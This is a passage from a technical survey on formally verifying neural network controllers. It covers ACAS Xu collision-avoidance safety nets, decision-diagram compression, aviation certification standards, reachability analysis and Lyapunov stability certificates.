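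The properties may also be wrong. When Boniol and colleagues checked the original ten on the tables, four failed on at least one table. One is the rule that a near intruder approaching from the left should trigger a strong right turn. It holds in three tables and fails in the two for encounters where the previous advisory was a right turn. Two of the other failures are less clear. Katz and colleagues stated those properties in terms of the score for "clear of conflict", but Boniol and colleagues kept only the advisories, so they must have tested a reworded version. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as the ground truth. An engineer who has to make a network match the table needs to compare the two everywhere instead of checking properties.

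### The safety net, box by box

Damour and colleagues designed such a check and combined it with a fallback, which they call a safety net. Each box spans the gap between neighbouring values on the table's grid, so the table has an entry at each corner of the box and none inside.

The allowed advisories for each box are those that the table has at the corners. A verifier determines which advisories the network can issue for inputs in the box, and the box passes if all of them are allowed. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network has to issue that one throughout to pass. If some corners have "clear of conflict" and others "weak left", the network may issue either at any point in the box, but a single input that produces "strong right" makes the box fail.

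DeepPoly, a tool that uses linear bounds, first checks every box and either proves that it passes or returns no answer. The boxes without an answer go to two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet. Any box that still lacks a proof joins the safety net, and the aircraft stores that box's coordinates and the table entries it needs. In flight, a check module tests whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the advisory comes from the table entries, and otherwise it comes from the network.

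To keep the number of boxes manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 414 for the intruder, and set the vertical time to zero. Only the distance and the two angles vary, which leaves 304,000 boxes. They tested three network designs, one of them Katz and colleagues' original. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes per design, and the other two solvers took another 48 to 63 hours.

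With the original networks, the failed boxes take up 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 boxes, so 87% passed. Damour and colleagues' own networks did better, but the published figures differ on how much. In their text, they give about 4 kB, or 170 boxes, whereas Christensen and colleagues cite 162 kB and 39 kB from the same study, or about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes. Even at 162 kB, about 98% of the boxes passed. The reported size of the networks is harder to explain, because Christensen and colleagues quote 122 to 218 MB, but 45 networks of the shapes that Damour and colleagues describe would need less than 10 MB.

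In the 87% of boxes with a single advisory, a pass means that the network and the table agree completely. In the others, a pass guarantees less, because the network may issue "clear of conflict" exactly at a corner where the table has "weak left", as long as another corner has "clear of conflict". Damour and colleagues claim that their system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, which is stronger than the condition they check. Boxes with more than one advisory lie on the boundaries between advisories, where the costs of the competing advisories are often close, so many of the mismatches may be harmless, but the proof does not establish this.

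The proof also covers only one pair of speeds. Damour and colleagues argue that this pair is the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft get similar advisories. That may be a reasonable engineering judgement, but it isn't part of the proof. Letting both speeds vary would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million, because each speed has 12 grid values, which form 11 intervals. At the same rate, the slower solvers would need eight to ten months of computing. Engineers could spread the boxes over many machines, but a box with five varying inputs is usually harder to settle than one with three. If 13% of the boxes failed, as before, the safety net would contain 4.9 million boxes and take up nearly 200 MB.

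### Checking grid points instead of boxes

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, do not use solvers. Their system first rounds the current state to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only grid points as input. They can therefore run the network on every grid point and store those where it issues the wrong advisory.

This makes verification an ordinary computation. They applied the method to two open-source stand-ins for the real system, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and VCAS has nine with about 4.05 million each. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured, evaluating all the points should take less than a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS. If engineers run the check with the code and hardware used in flight, they also avoid the gap between real-number proofs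 and rounded arithmetic that Szász and colleagues described.

Most of the study is a search for the network design that minimises total memory. Christensen and colleagues varied the activation function, the number and width of the layers, and the training target, and trained each combination five times. ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Training the networks to pick the right advisory, instead of reproducing all the scores, reduced the median number of stored points by at least a factor of ten. They trained and tested the networks on the complete table. This is fine here because the network will never receive an input outside the table, though testing on the training data would normally be a serious mistake.

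The final HCAS networks gave the right advisory on 99.65% of the points and take up 4.76 MiB together with their stored exceptions. The VCAS networks reached 97.77% and take up 222.83 MiB, almost all of it for the exceptions. Training on one workstation took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS. A lookup takes about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the ACAS Xu tables need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables than ACAS Xu. At one byte per grid point for the advisory, a plain table would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so both safety nets are larger than the tables they replace. For HCAS, the networks alone (3.22 MiB) are larger than the table. Much of the VCAS total comes from the storage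 format, which uses about 280 bytes for each exception when 17 would be enough. Christensen and colleagues estimate that fixing this would shrink VCAS to 20 MiB. But a plain table would need only about 17 MiB if it stored each advisory in half a byte, which is enough to distinguish nine advisories. The study shows that the method works, but its results for these two systems are no reason to prefer the method to a plain table.

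Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes are not a reliable guide to a production system. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and covers shorter distances than the real standard requires. They estimate that a table over the full ranges would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, more than 20,000 times as many as HCAS has.

Their guarantee also holds only at the grid points. The bearing grid has steps of nine degrees, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, and at the far end of the range it can shift the distance by 4,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues say the original implementations interpolate the scores between grid points, and call their own rounding a deliberate deviation, but Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu itself as reading the nearest grid point. If Christensen and colleagues are right, a system can match every table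 entry and still issue a different advisory from the original between grid points.

### An exact diagram of the same tables

Boniol and colleagues drop the network and compress the tables without any error. They use binary decision diagrams, which work like flowcharts of yes/no questions. A diagram stores identical parts of a decision tree once and skips questions that cannot change the answer. For the rule "$y$ and ($x$ or $z$)", a full decision tree tests all three variables on every path and needs seven question nodes. A diagram that starts with $y$ needs three. If $y$ is false, the answer is no. Otherwise the diagram tests $x$, and it tests $z$ only if $x$ is false.

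Excluding the previous advisory, an ACAS Xu state fits into 30 bits, which the diagram tests one at a time. The method compresses well because large connected regions of the table have the same advisory. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values with a Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ in only one bit, so that neighbouring states tend to share parts of the diagram. The order in which the bits are tested also affects the diagram's size. For the table used after a strong right turn, an automatic search for a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

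Each of the five finished diagrams compiles to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB of code. Boniol and colleagues ran this code on every table entry and found no differences between its output and the table. The whole grid is certified, so the aircraft needs neither a fallback nor a membership test. To check a property, the tool builds a diagram of the states that meet the precondition but get a forbidden advisory. If the diagram is empty, the property holds on the grid. Otherwise, the diagram contains every counterexample on the grid.

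The table below compares the designs, although they cover different parts of the problem. The checking times for the grid-point safety nets are the estimates given above.

| Design | What it covers | Memory | Average lookup | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | All grid states, with scores | 944 MB per table | 123 µs | None |
| Networks alone | All states, no guarantee | 0.5 MB per table | 1.6 µs | None |
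| Safety net on boxes (2021) | One pair of speeds, vertical time zero | Up to 1 MB on top of the networks | Not reported | 48 to 63 hours |
| Safety net on grid points, HCAS (2026) | Grid states at one pair of speeds | 4.8 MiB | 20 µs | Under a minute |
| Safety net on grid points, VCAS (2026) | Grid states | 223 MiB | 46 µs | Half an hour |
| Decision diagrams (2026) | All grid states, advisories only | 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table | 0.45 µs | Not reported |

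The memory comparison somewhat overstates the diagrams' advantage, because the original tables store five scores per state and the diagrams store only the best advisory. A table of advisories alone would take about 90 MB, so the diagrams are 30 to 50 times smaller rather than several hundred times. For comparison, Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate of 65 MB or more per table for networks with a safety net, in a setting with one input fixed.

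Lookup time hardly matters in choosing between the diagrams and the networks, because the slowest single lookup took 16 milliseconds and the system has one second. On four embedded boards, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514. The network timings also look odd. The fastest network lookup on the desktop took 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for a processor to do some 13,000 multiplications.

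### When the network is still worth having

For a single intruder and tables of this size, the decision diagrams look like the better choice. All five together need about 12 MB, against 2.4 MB for the 45 networks, but unlike the networks they reproduce every table entry. The networks would be preferable only under a very tight memory limit, and their size advantage shrinks once they need a safety net.

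The best argument for a network is that it outputs a score for each advisory. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for all of them before it selects an advisory, and the diagrams no longer contain those scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. A network trained on the scores provides them without extra memory. However, neither kind of safety net certifies the scores. Damour and colleagues prove only which advisories the network can issue, and Christensen and colleagues' final networks no longer learn the scores. A network for several intruders would need a new certificate, such as a bound on the error of each score.

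A network could also have an advantage between grid points. If the reference system interpolates, the box proofs are the only ones here that cover the states in between, even if their condition is loose near the boundaries. The comparison could also change at full resolution, where nobody in these studies has built a diagram or a safety net.

Most neural controllers have no lookup table to fall back on. For a network trained on camera images, for example, there is no list of correct answers to compress, so neither a table-based safety net nor a decision diagram is possible.

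### From failed boxes to an approval argument

Damour and colleagues present their argument for approval as a 120-element assurance case, which links each claim to the evidence for it. They treat the lookup tables' advisories as the requirements for the network because the tables are already part of an aviation standard.

The per-box results support the robustness claim that the engineers have found and dealt with every situation in which the network is unreliable. The list of failed boxes is the evidence that they have found these situations, and they deal with them by switching to the table entries. Damour and colleagues also include simulated encounters that compare the new system with the tables, in case an authority does not accept agreement with the tables as sufficient for a component whose workings nobody can trace. Agreement is a one-step property, so separate closed-loop proofs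 have to establish that the advisories keep the aircraft apart.

Christensen and colleagues link their grid-point results to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA asks applicants for a numerical bound on how well a trained model generalises, but concedes that bounds from statistical theory are often too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues answer that the error over the grid is exactly zero once the exceptions are stored. That is true, and rounding ensures that the network receives only grid points, but an applicant would still have to justify the rounding.

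The standard meant to organise such evidence comes from a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe (working group WG-114) and SAE International in the United States (committee G-34). Its number is ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE, though some papers call it AS6983. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) fitted the ACAS Xu argument to an early draft and warned that parts of the argument might have to change with the final text.

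As planned, the standard described by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* adds a development cycle for the trained model, from requirements and data to verification, and connects it to existing software and hardware rules. Its first edition covers only assurance levels C and D, the less critical ones, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. This could exclude ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues note that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, and functions with such consequences normally belong to level A or B. A safety net may not help, since EASA does not lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system.

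Evidence about individual boxes or grid points may appeal more to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the standard focuses on the development process and covers the deployed model too little. A list of every place where that model fails is evidence about the model itself. But the FAA has started with a far less critical system, a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to demonstrate that network's compliance.

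The standard was probably still unpublished in early autumn 2026. EUROCAE opened the draft for comments in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's page for the working group had listed 31 December 2026. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026. EASA's rules are not final either. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, and that a second proposal would apply them to individual areas of aviation.

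## Proving whole flights safe, cell by cell

A network can match the ACAS Xu tables in every box and still fail to keep two aircraft apart, because an encounter involves dozens of advisories and each one changes the situation for the next. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe one such failure. An aircraft slightly below an intruder gets the advisory to descend, but the pilot reacts late and climbs for another three seconds, which takes the aircraft above the intruder. The system now advises a climb, but the pilot has begun to follow the old advisory and descends. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft collide, even though every advisory was right for the aircraft's altitude when the system issued it.

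A one-step check cannot detect this, so the proof must model how the aircraft move and cover every path they could take through the cells.

### Following the aircraft from cell to cell

Julian and Kochenderfer demonstrated their method on VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, the previous advisory, and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. If they are within 100 feet vertically at that moment, the encounter counts as a near mid-air collision.

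The method divides the states into cells. For each cell $S$, a verifier finds the set $A_S$ of all advisories that the network issues somewhere in the cell. The method then assumes that the network could issue any of them anywhere in the cell. If $g(s, a)$ is the state one second after advisory $a$ in state $s$, the aircraft can get from $S$ to

$$R_S = \{\, g(s,a) : s \in S,\ a \in A_S \,\}.$$

Every cell that overlaps $R_S$ counts as reachable one second later. The calculation starts with all the cells at 40 seconds whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and repeats this step until the countdown ends. If no reachable cell then overlaps the collision zone, no collision is possible. (In a system without a countdown, the calculation can stop once a step adds no new cells.)

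Suppose the cells are 50 feet tall and the intruder is 200 to 250 feet above an aircraft that is descending at 5 to 10 feet per second. The network advises a faster descent, and the model lets the pilot accelerate downwards at a quarter to a third of gravity. One second later, the intruder is 209 to 265 feet above. This range overlaps two cells, so the method marks everything from 200 to 300 feet as reachable. The next step starts again from 200 feet, although the intruder must be at least 209 feet above.

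The VerticalCAS grid has 3.65 million cells. With nine possible advisories per cell, this makes 32.8 million queries, which took the Reluplex solver 175 CPU-hours, or about 20 milliseconds each. Julian and Kochenderfer thereby proved that no collision can occur if the intruder flies level and the pilot reacts at once and accelerates within the assumed limits. When they let the pilot accelerate at up to half of gravity, the proof failed. It also failed with a pilot delay of three seconds, for the reason described above, but they restored it by forbidding the system to reverse the direction of its advisories more than once.

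*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) applies the cell method to HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. It proves a separation of at least 1,046 feet, well above the 500 feet that count as a near collision. The proof failed when the assumed dynamics were loosened slightly or when the intruder was as fast as the aircraft itself. One remedy was to train a network that issues advisories earlier, which keeps the aircraft further apart but alerts pilots more often.

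### From reachable to how likely

The cell method only distinguishes between reachable and unreachable. If pilots might do something very unlikely that leads to a collision, the whole system fails the check. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore compute an upper bound on the probability of a collision from each cell. (Guy Katz, of *Reluplex*, is a different researcher.)

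They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, like the one from which the ACAS Xu designers computed their tables. An action has several possible outcomes $i$ with probabilities $p_i$. Cells in the collision zone get the bound 1. Every other cell $c$ gets

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c'),$$

where $A_c$ is again the set of advisories that the network could issue in the cell and $C_i$ contains the cells that the aircraft could reach under outcome $i$. Both maxima err on the side of danger. The outer one picks the worst advisory, and the inner one picks the worst cell for each outcome.

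In their model, a pilot who has received a climb advisory accelerates upwards moderately with probability 50%, upwards strongly with 30%, and downwards with 20%. Suppose the worst cells for these outcomes have bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.40. The current cell's bound is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.093. If the best cells within reach have bounds of 0, 0 and 0.10, the same sum gives 0.02. The true probability could be anywhere below 0.093, and only smaller cells can narrow the gap.

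Making all the cells small would take too much computation, so the method splits them selectively. It starts with one cell covering the whole domain and keeps splitting any cell in which a verifier finds more than one possible advisory, down to a minimum size. To save time, the program first runs the network at the corners of the cell. If two corners get different advisories, the cell needs splitting anyway, so the program skips the verifier and splits only along the dimensions in which the corners differ. For the full problem, this took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

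During the probability calculation, the method splits cells again wherever the best and worst next cells differ by more than a threshold. Sydney Katz and colleagues tested this on a smaller problem, in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second:

| Splitting | Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| By advisory only | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
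| Threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Threshold 0.005, plus splits where advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells.

The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. From any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near collision is below 6.05%. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending steeply, with the intruder about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 4.73%.

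A 6% chance of a near collision would be too high to approve an aircraft system, but the figure is a bound for the worst starting cell, not an average over real encounters. The aircraft model is also pessimistic, since the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction a fifth of the time after any advisory to climb or descend. When Sydney Katz and colleagues evaluated the original lookup table under the same model, its probabilities were only slightly lower than the network's bounds, so the model probably accounts for much of the figure. The guarantee depends on these assumed probabilities, which are harder to justify than a limit on acceleration. Early in the project, however, the method did reveal an error in the input limits used to generate the networks.

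### Loose network bounds and loose dynamics bounds

A false alarm occurs when the calculation reaches a collision cell that the real system would never reach. One cause is loose bounds on the network. The method allows every advisory in $A_S$ throughout the cell, even if the network issues one of them only in a tiny part of it. The other cause is loose bounds on the dynamics, as in the altitude example, where the method rounded a range of 56 feet up to 100.

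The table above suggests that the dynamics matter more in this system. Splitting cells by advisory left the bound at 1, which gives no information. Splitting them where the next cells differed brought it down to about 3%. The final refinement, aimed at the network's advisories, quadrupled the computing time for a small improvement. This ranking may not hold for other controllers, particularly those with larger networks or continuous outputs.

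Julian and Kochenderfer measured the combined effect on a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added a disturbance to the car's engine and asked how strong it could get before the car might fail to reach the top. With 341,523 cells, their method proved that the car would reach the top at disturbances up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car succeeded at disturbances below 0.5. So the proof covered about half the range of disturbances the controller could probably handle.

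The same experiment shows why the method needs a verifier to find the advisories. Testing 100 random points in each cell missed one of the 344,127 combinations of cell and advisory. ReluVal, a verifier based on interval bounds, found them all in 73 seconds, less than half the time the sampling took, while Reluplex took 16 hours.

Work from 2026 addresses both kinds of looseness. Hjort and Rezine's angled cuts reduce the number of splits needed to bound a network, although they measured this on one-step properties. Li and colleagues' tool can bound the controller and the physics as a single function, so the bound can preserve the link between each state and its action. The cell method loses this link because it analyses the controller and the physics separately. However, this separation lets it work with any verifier and lets engineers change the aircraft model without checking the network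 again.

### Searching backwards from the collision

A forward method computes everything the system might do, including much that has nothing to do with collisions. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot heading for an obstacle, which it passes on one side or the other depending on its exact starting position. A forward method that encloses all possible positions in a single convex shape raises a false alarm, because the shape includes the space between the two routes, where the obstacle is. A backward method starts from the obstacle and computes which states lead to it. If none of them is a possible starting state, the robot is safe.

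A network cannot simply run in reverse, because a ReLU output of zero, for instance, could come from any negative input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid this problem by rounding the state to the centre of a small cell before it reaches the network, much as Christensen and colleagues round to grid points. One run of the network then replaces a verification query.

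Their search begins with all the states in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, divided into small sets. For a fixed rate of turn, one second of flight is a linear transformation of the state, so the program can invert it and compute exactly where the aircraft were a second earlier. It then runs the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set and keeps those where the networks give the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this second by second, going backward. If no earlier states remain, that collision is impossible. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

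Bak and Tran made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 sets, using steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The search found collisions within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. These collisions occurred in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

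In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. A second case is more worrying, because the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The counterexamples do not show whether the original lookup tables would also fail in these encounters.

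Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number that earlier researchers had simulated to estimate the networks' collision risk. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they converged vertically, so most batches of converging encounters contained none. Across 150 million converging encounters, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964.

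The method can also prove safety in a restricted domain. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. At HorizontalCAS's fixed speeds, it took 61 seconds. Even if all 128 processors were busy throughout, that is about 2 CPU-hours, compared with 227 for the forward cell method, which used 74 million cells and smaller networks. But the comparison favours the backward search, because it checks for collisions only once per second and its proofs apply only to the rounded system. The original network could still behave differently between the rounded points, so an engineer who wants to rely on such a proof has to install the rounding in the aircraft.

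Rounding works less well for controllers with continuous outputs, such as a steering angle. For these, Rober, Katz and colleagues first compute all the states from which some permitted control could lead to the obstacle. They then bound the network's outputs over that set and discard the states from which no output within the bounds leads there. Splitting the set tightens the bounds at the current step. But the next step back has to use a single bound for the whole set just found, so some of the looseness returns. Beyond a certain point, more splitting of this kind no longer reduces the error.

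*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) overcame this limit by also splitting the obstacle and tracing each part back separately. This keeps the sets small at every step, but on its own it leaves the network bounds loose. Using both kinds of splitting reduced the error almost tenfold compared with either alone, in the same computing time.

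Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani do without a grid in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*. They pick a random state, simulate from it until the outcome is known, and then expand the trajectory into a tube of states that provably share that outcome. Repeating this gradually fills the domain with safe and unsafe regions. An engineer can stop at any time and treat whatever is left as uncertified. The method requires piecewise linear dynamics with no random disturbances.

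### A one-step check that covers the whole flight

Another way to avoid following trajectories is to derive the one-step property from the physics. Genin, Papusha and colleagues did this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* for a simple game in which an intruder tries to hit an aircraft. They call a state critical if the aircraft can still escape, but only by choosing the right action now. A controller that chooses correctly in every critical state will never collide, as long as it starts from a state where escape is possible. Only 185,000 of the 23.2 million cells were critical, so the computationally heavy check covered less than 1% of the domain. The network passed in 21,400 of them, and over 90% of the others contained an actual counterexample. Only 9.9% of scenarios in random play entered a critical cell, so ordinary testing would have made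 this controller look much better.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, NeurIPS 2024) presents a general version of this idea. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. Researchers use logic and calculus to prove, without considering any network, that a system obeying the rule stays safe forever. The verifier then only has to prove that the network obeys the rule.

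Cruise control is a simple example. A car is closing in on the one ahead at speed $v$, with a gap $p$ between them. It can brake at up to $B$, so it needs a gap of more than $v^2/2B$ to avoid a crash. If the controller picks an acceleration $a$ and holds it for $T$ seconds, and the car is still closing in at the end, the choice is safe when

$$p - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}.$$

The left side is the gap that remains after $T$ seconds, and the right side is the gap the car will then need. With a gap of 25 metres, a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and one decision per second, an acceleration of 1 m/s² is allowed because it leaves 14.5 metres and the car needs 12.1. An acceleration of 2 m/s² is not allowed, because it leaves 14 metres and the car needs 14.4. If the network satisfies this condition whenever the current gap is sufficient, the gap will also be sufficient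 at the next decision and at every later one. The proof has no time limit, whereas the forward cell method covers only the seconds it computes.

The condition contains a square, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which replaces the curved conditions with linear bounds and divides the inputs into regions that an ordinary verifier can handle. A violation found this way might result only from the approximation, so Mosaic checks it within the surrounding region where no ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear there, so a solver can test the original curved condition exactly. Dividing the inputs into regions also greatly reduces the number of queries. For the aircraft problem, a naive rewriting could produce 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

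Teuber and colleagues applied the tools to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, using an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe in earlier work. The intruder flies level, and the loss of horizontal separation is 6 to 40 seconds away. Each row of the table is a separate network:

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
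| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

Finding a first violation took between two minutes and an hour and a half, and most of the time went into listing the rest. In one violation, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two safe results do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and both networks have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

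Julian and Kochenderfer had found VerticalCAS safe against a level intruder. Their result does not contradict VerSAILLE's, because they used smaller networks and considered only states that the aircraft can reach from the start of an encounter. VerSAILLE checks every state from which the envelope guarantees an escape, even if the network would never bring the aircraft there. Sydney Katz and colleagues criticise an earlier worst-case analysis for including unreachable states, and some of the regions in the table may be harmless because the aircraft would never enter them. Restricting the check to reachable states would remove those regions, but it would again require following trajectories, which takes more computation and gives less precise results.

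Teuber and colleagues suggest using the complete list of unsafe regions to retrain the network or to build a fallback controller. An aircraft with such a fallback would not necessarily have to store all 49,428 regions, since it could instead check whether each proposed advisory meets the envelope's condition. Engineers could then use the list to estimate in advance how often the fallback would have to act.

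The method requires a proven envelope for the physical system. One already existed for vertical collision avoidance, but many robots don't have one, and engineers may instead have to train a Lyapunov function, a quantity that provably decreases at every step, along with the controller.

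## Stability certificates for a region around a target state

Many controllers have to bring a system to a target state and keep it there. A drone should return to hovering after a gust, and a cart that balances a pole should bring the pole back upright. This claim has no time limit, so following trajectories for a fixed number of seconds cannot prove it. Control engineers instead look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state $x$ a number $V(x)$, much like an energy. $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory. The starting states from which the system converges to the target form the target's region of attraction. A stability certificate proves that some set of states, ideally a large one, lies inside that region.

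### Why passing boxes do not add up to a safe region

Take a system whose state is a single number, with the target at 0. Suppose the controller and the physics together give

$$x_{t+1} = -0.8\,x_t + 2.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_t - 0.5).$$

Above −0.5 the ReLU outputs zero, so each step moves the state to the other side of the target, at 80% of its previous distance. Below −0.5 the ReLU adds a correction that soon becomes far too strong as the state decreases. The function $V(x) = |x|$ decreases at every step from any state above −0.55 except the target.

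Suppose we split the range from −1 to 1 into eight intervals of width 0.25 and test whether $V$ falls throughout each one. The six intervals from −0.5 to 1 pass. But a system that starts at 1 moves first to −0.8, which is in an interval that failed, then to 1.3, −1.04 and 2.02, and never comes back.

A level set avoids this problem. It contains all the states where $V$ is at most some number $c$. For $c = 0.5$, the set runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and all four of its intervals pass. Each step from a state in this set lowers $V$, and every state with a lower value is also in the set, so the system cannot leave. Since $V$ falls by 20% per step, it is below 1% of its starting value after 21 steps.

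The level set is usually smaller than the true region of attraction, which in this example runs from about −0.63 to 0.79. From 0.7, the system moves to −0.56, 0.58 and −0.46 and then converges, even though $V$ rises once on the way. A better $V$ recovers most of the difference. If $V$ is $x$ for positive states and $1.24|x|$ for negative ones, the same argument certifies nearly everything from −0.625 to 0.775. This is a good reason to train $V$ along with the controller instead of fixing it in advance.

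*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) presents a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. Its Lyapunov function falls on a larger set than any level set within the tested domain, which the paper presents as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the certified one. The true region may be larger, but this doesn't prove it. In the example above, $V$ also falls at 1, and the system diverges from there.

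Level sets also make the membership test simple. The running system computes $V$ once and compares it with $c$, so it doesn't need to store a list of boxes.

### A criterion with two levels

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller and a Lyapunov function $V$ together. Their systems run in continuous time, so $V$ has to fall at every instant. This means that its rate of change, $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)$, has to be negative, where $f(x)$ is the velocity of the state under the controller.

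The first stage trains $V$ to resemble a function from the work of the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. That function adds up the distance from the target along the trajectory from a given state and compresses the total into the range from 0 to 1. States whose trajectories never converge get exactly 1, so the states below 1 form the region of attraction. Training needs examples from both sides of this boundary, but random sampling rarely finds states inside it. For the cartpole, a cart balancing a pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. The program therefore searches for states where the current $V$ is low and states where it is close to 1. It also simulates trajectories and enlarges the box to hold all those that converge. For the double integrator, a mass pushed by a limited force, the box grew from ±1 in both variables to ±27.6 and ±9.6.

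The second stage searches for states that violate the decrease condition and trains on them. A verifier then has to prove two conditions for a box $\Omega$ and two levels $c_1 < c_2$. The first is that

$$c_1 < V(x) \le c_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0$$

for every $x$ in $\Omega$. The second is that wherever $V$ is at most $c_2$ on the surface of the box, the velocity points inwards.

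Together, these conditions keep the system in the outer set, where $V \le c_2$. To leave, it would have to cross the surface of the box, which the second condition rules out, or raise $V$ above $c_2$, which the first rules out. $V$ keeps falling between the two levels, so the system reaches the inner set, where $V \le c_1$, in finite time. It then stays there for the same reason.

The criterion does not prove that the system converges to the target itself. The trained $V$ is only approximately zero there, so small violations near the target are unavoidable, and the criterion uses the inner set to exclude them. Li and colleagues report that the inner set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region's volume, but it is wider than that figure suggests. For the double integrator, it has 0.014% of the region's area and about 1% of its width, assuming the two have the same shape. For the cartpole,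 which has four state variables, 0.003% of the volume corresponds to about 7% of the width under the same assumption.

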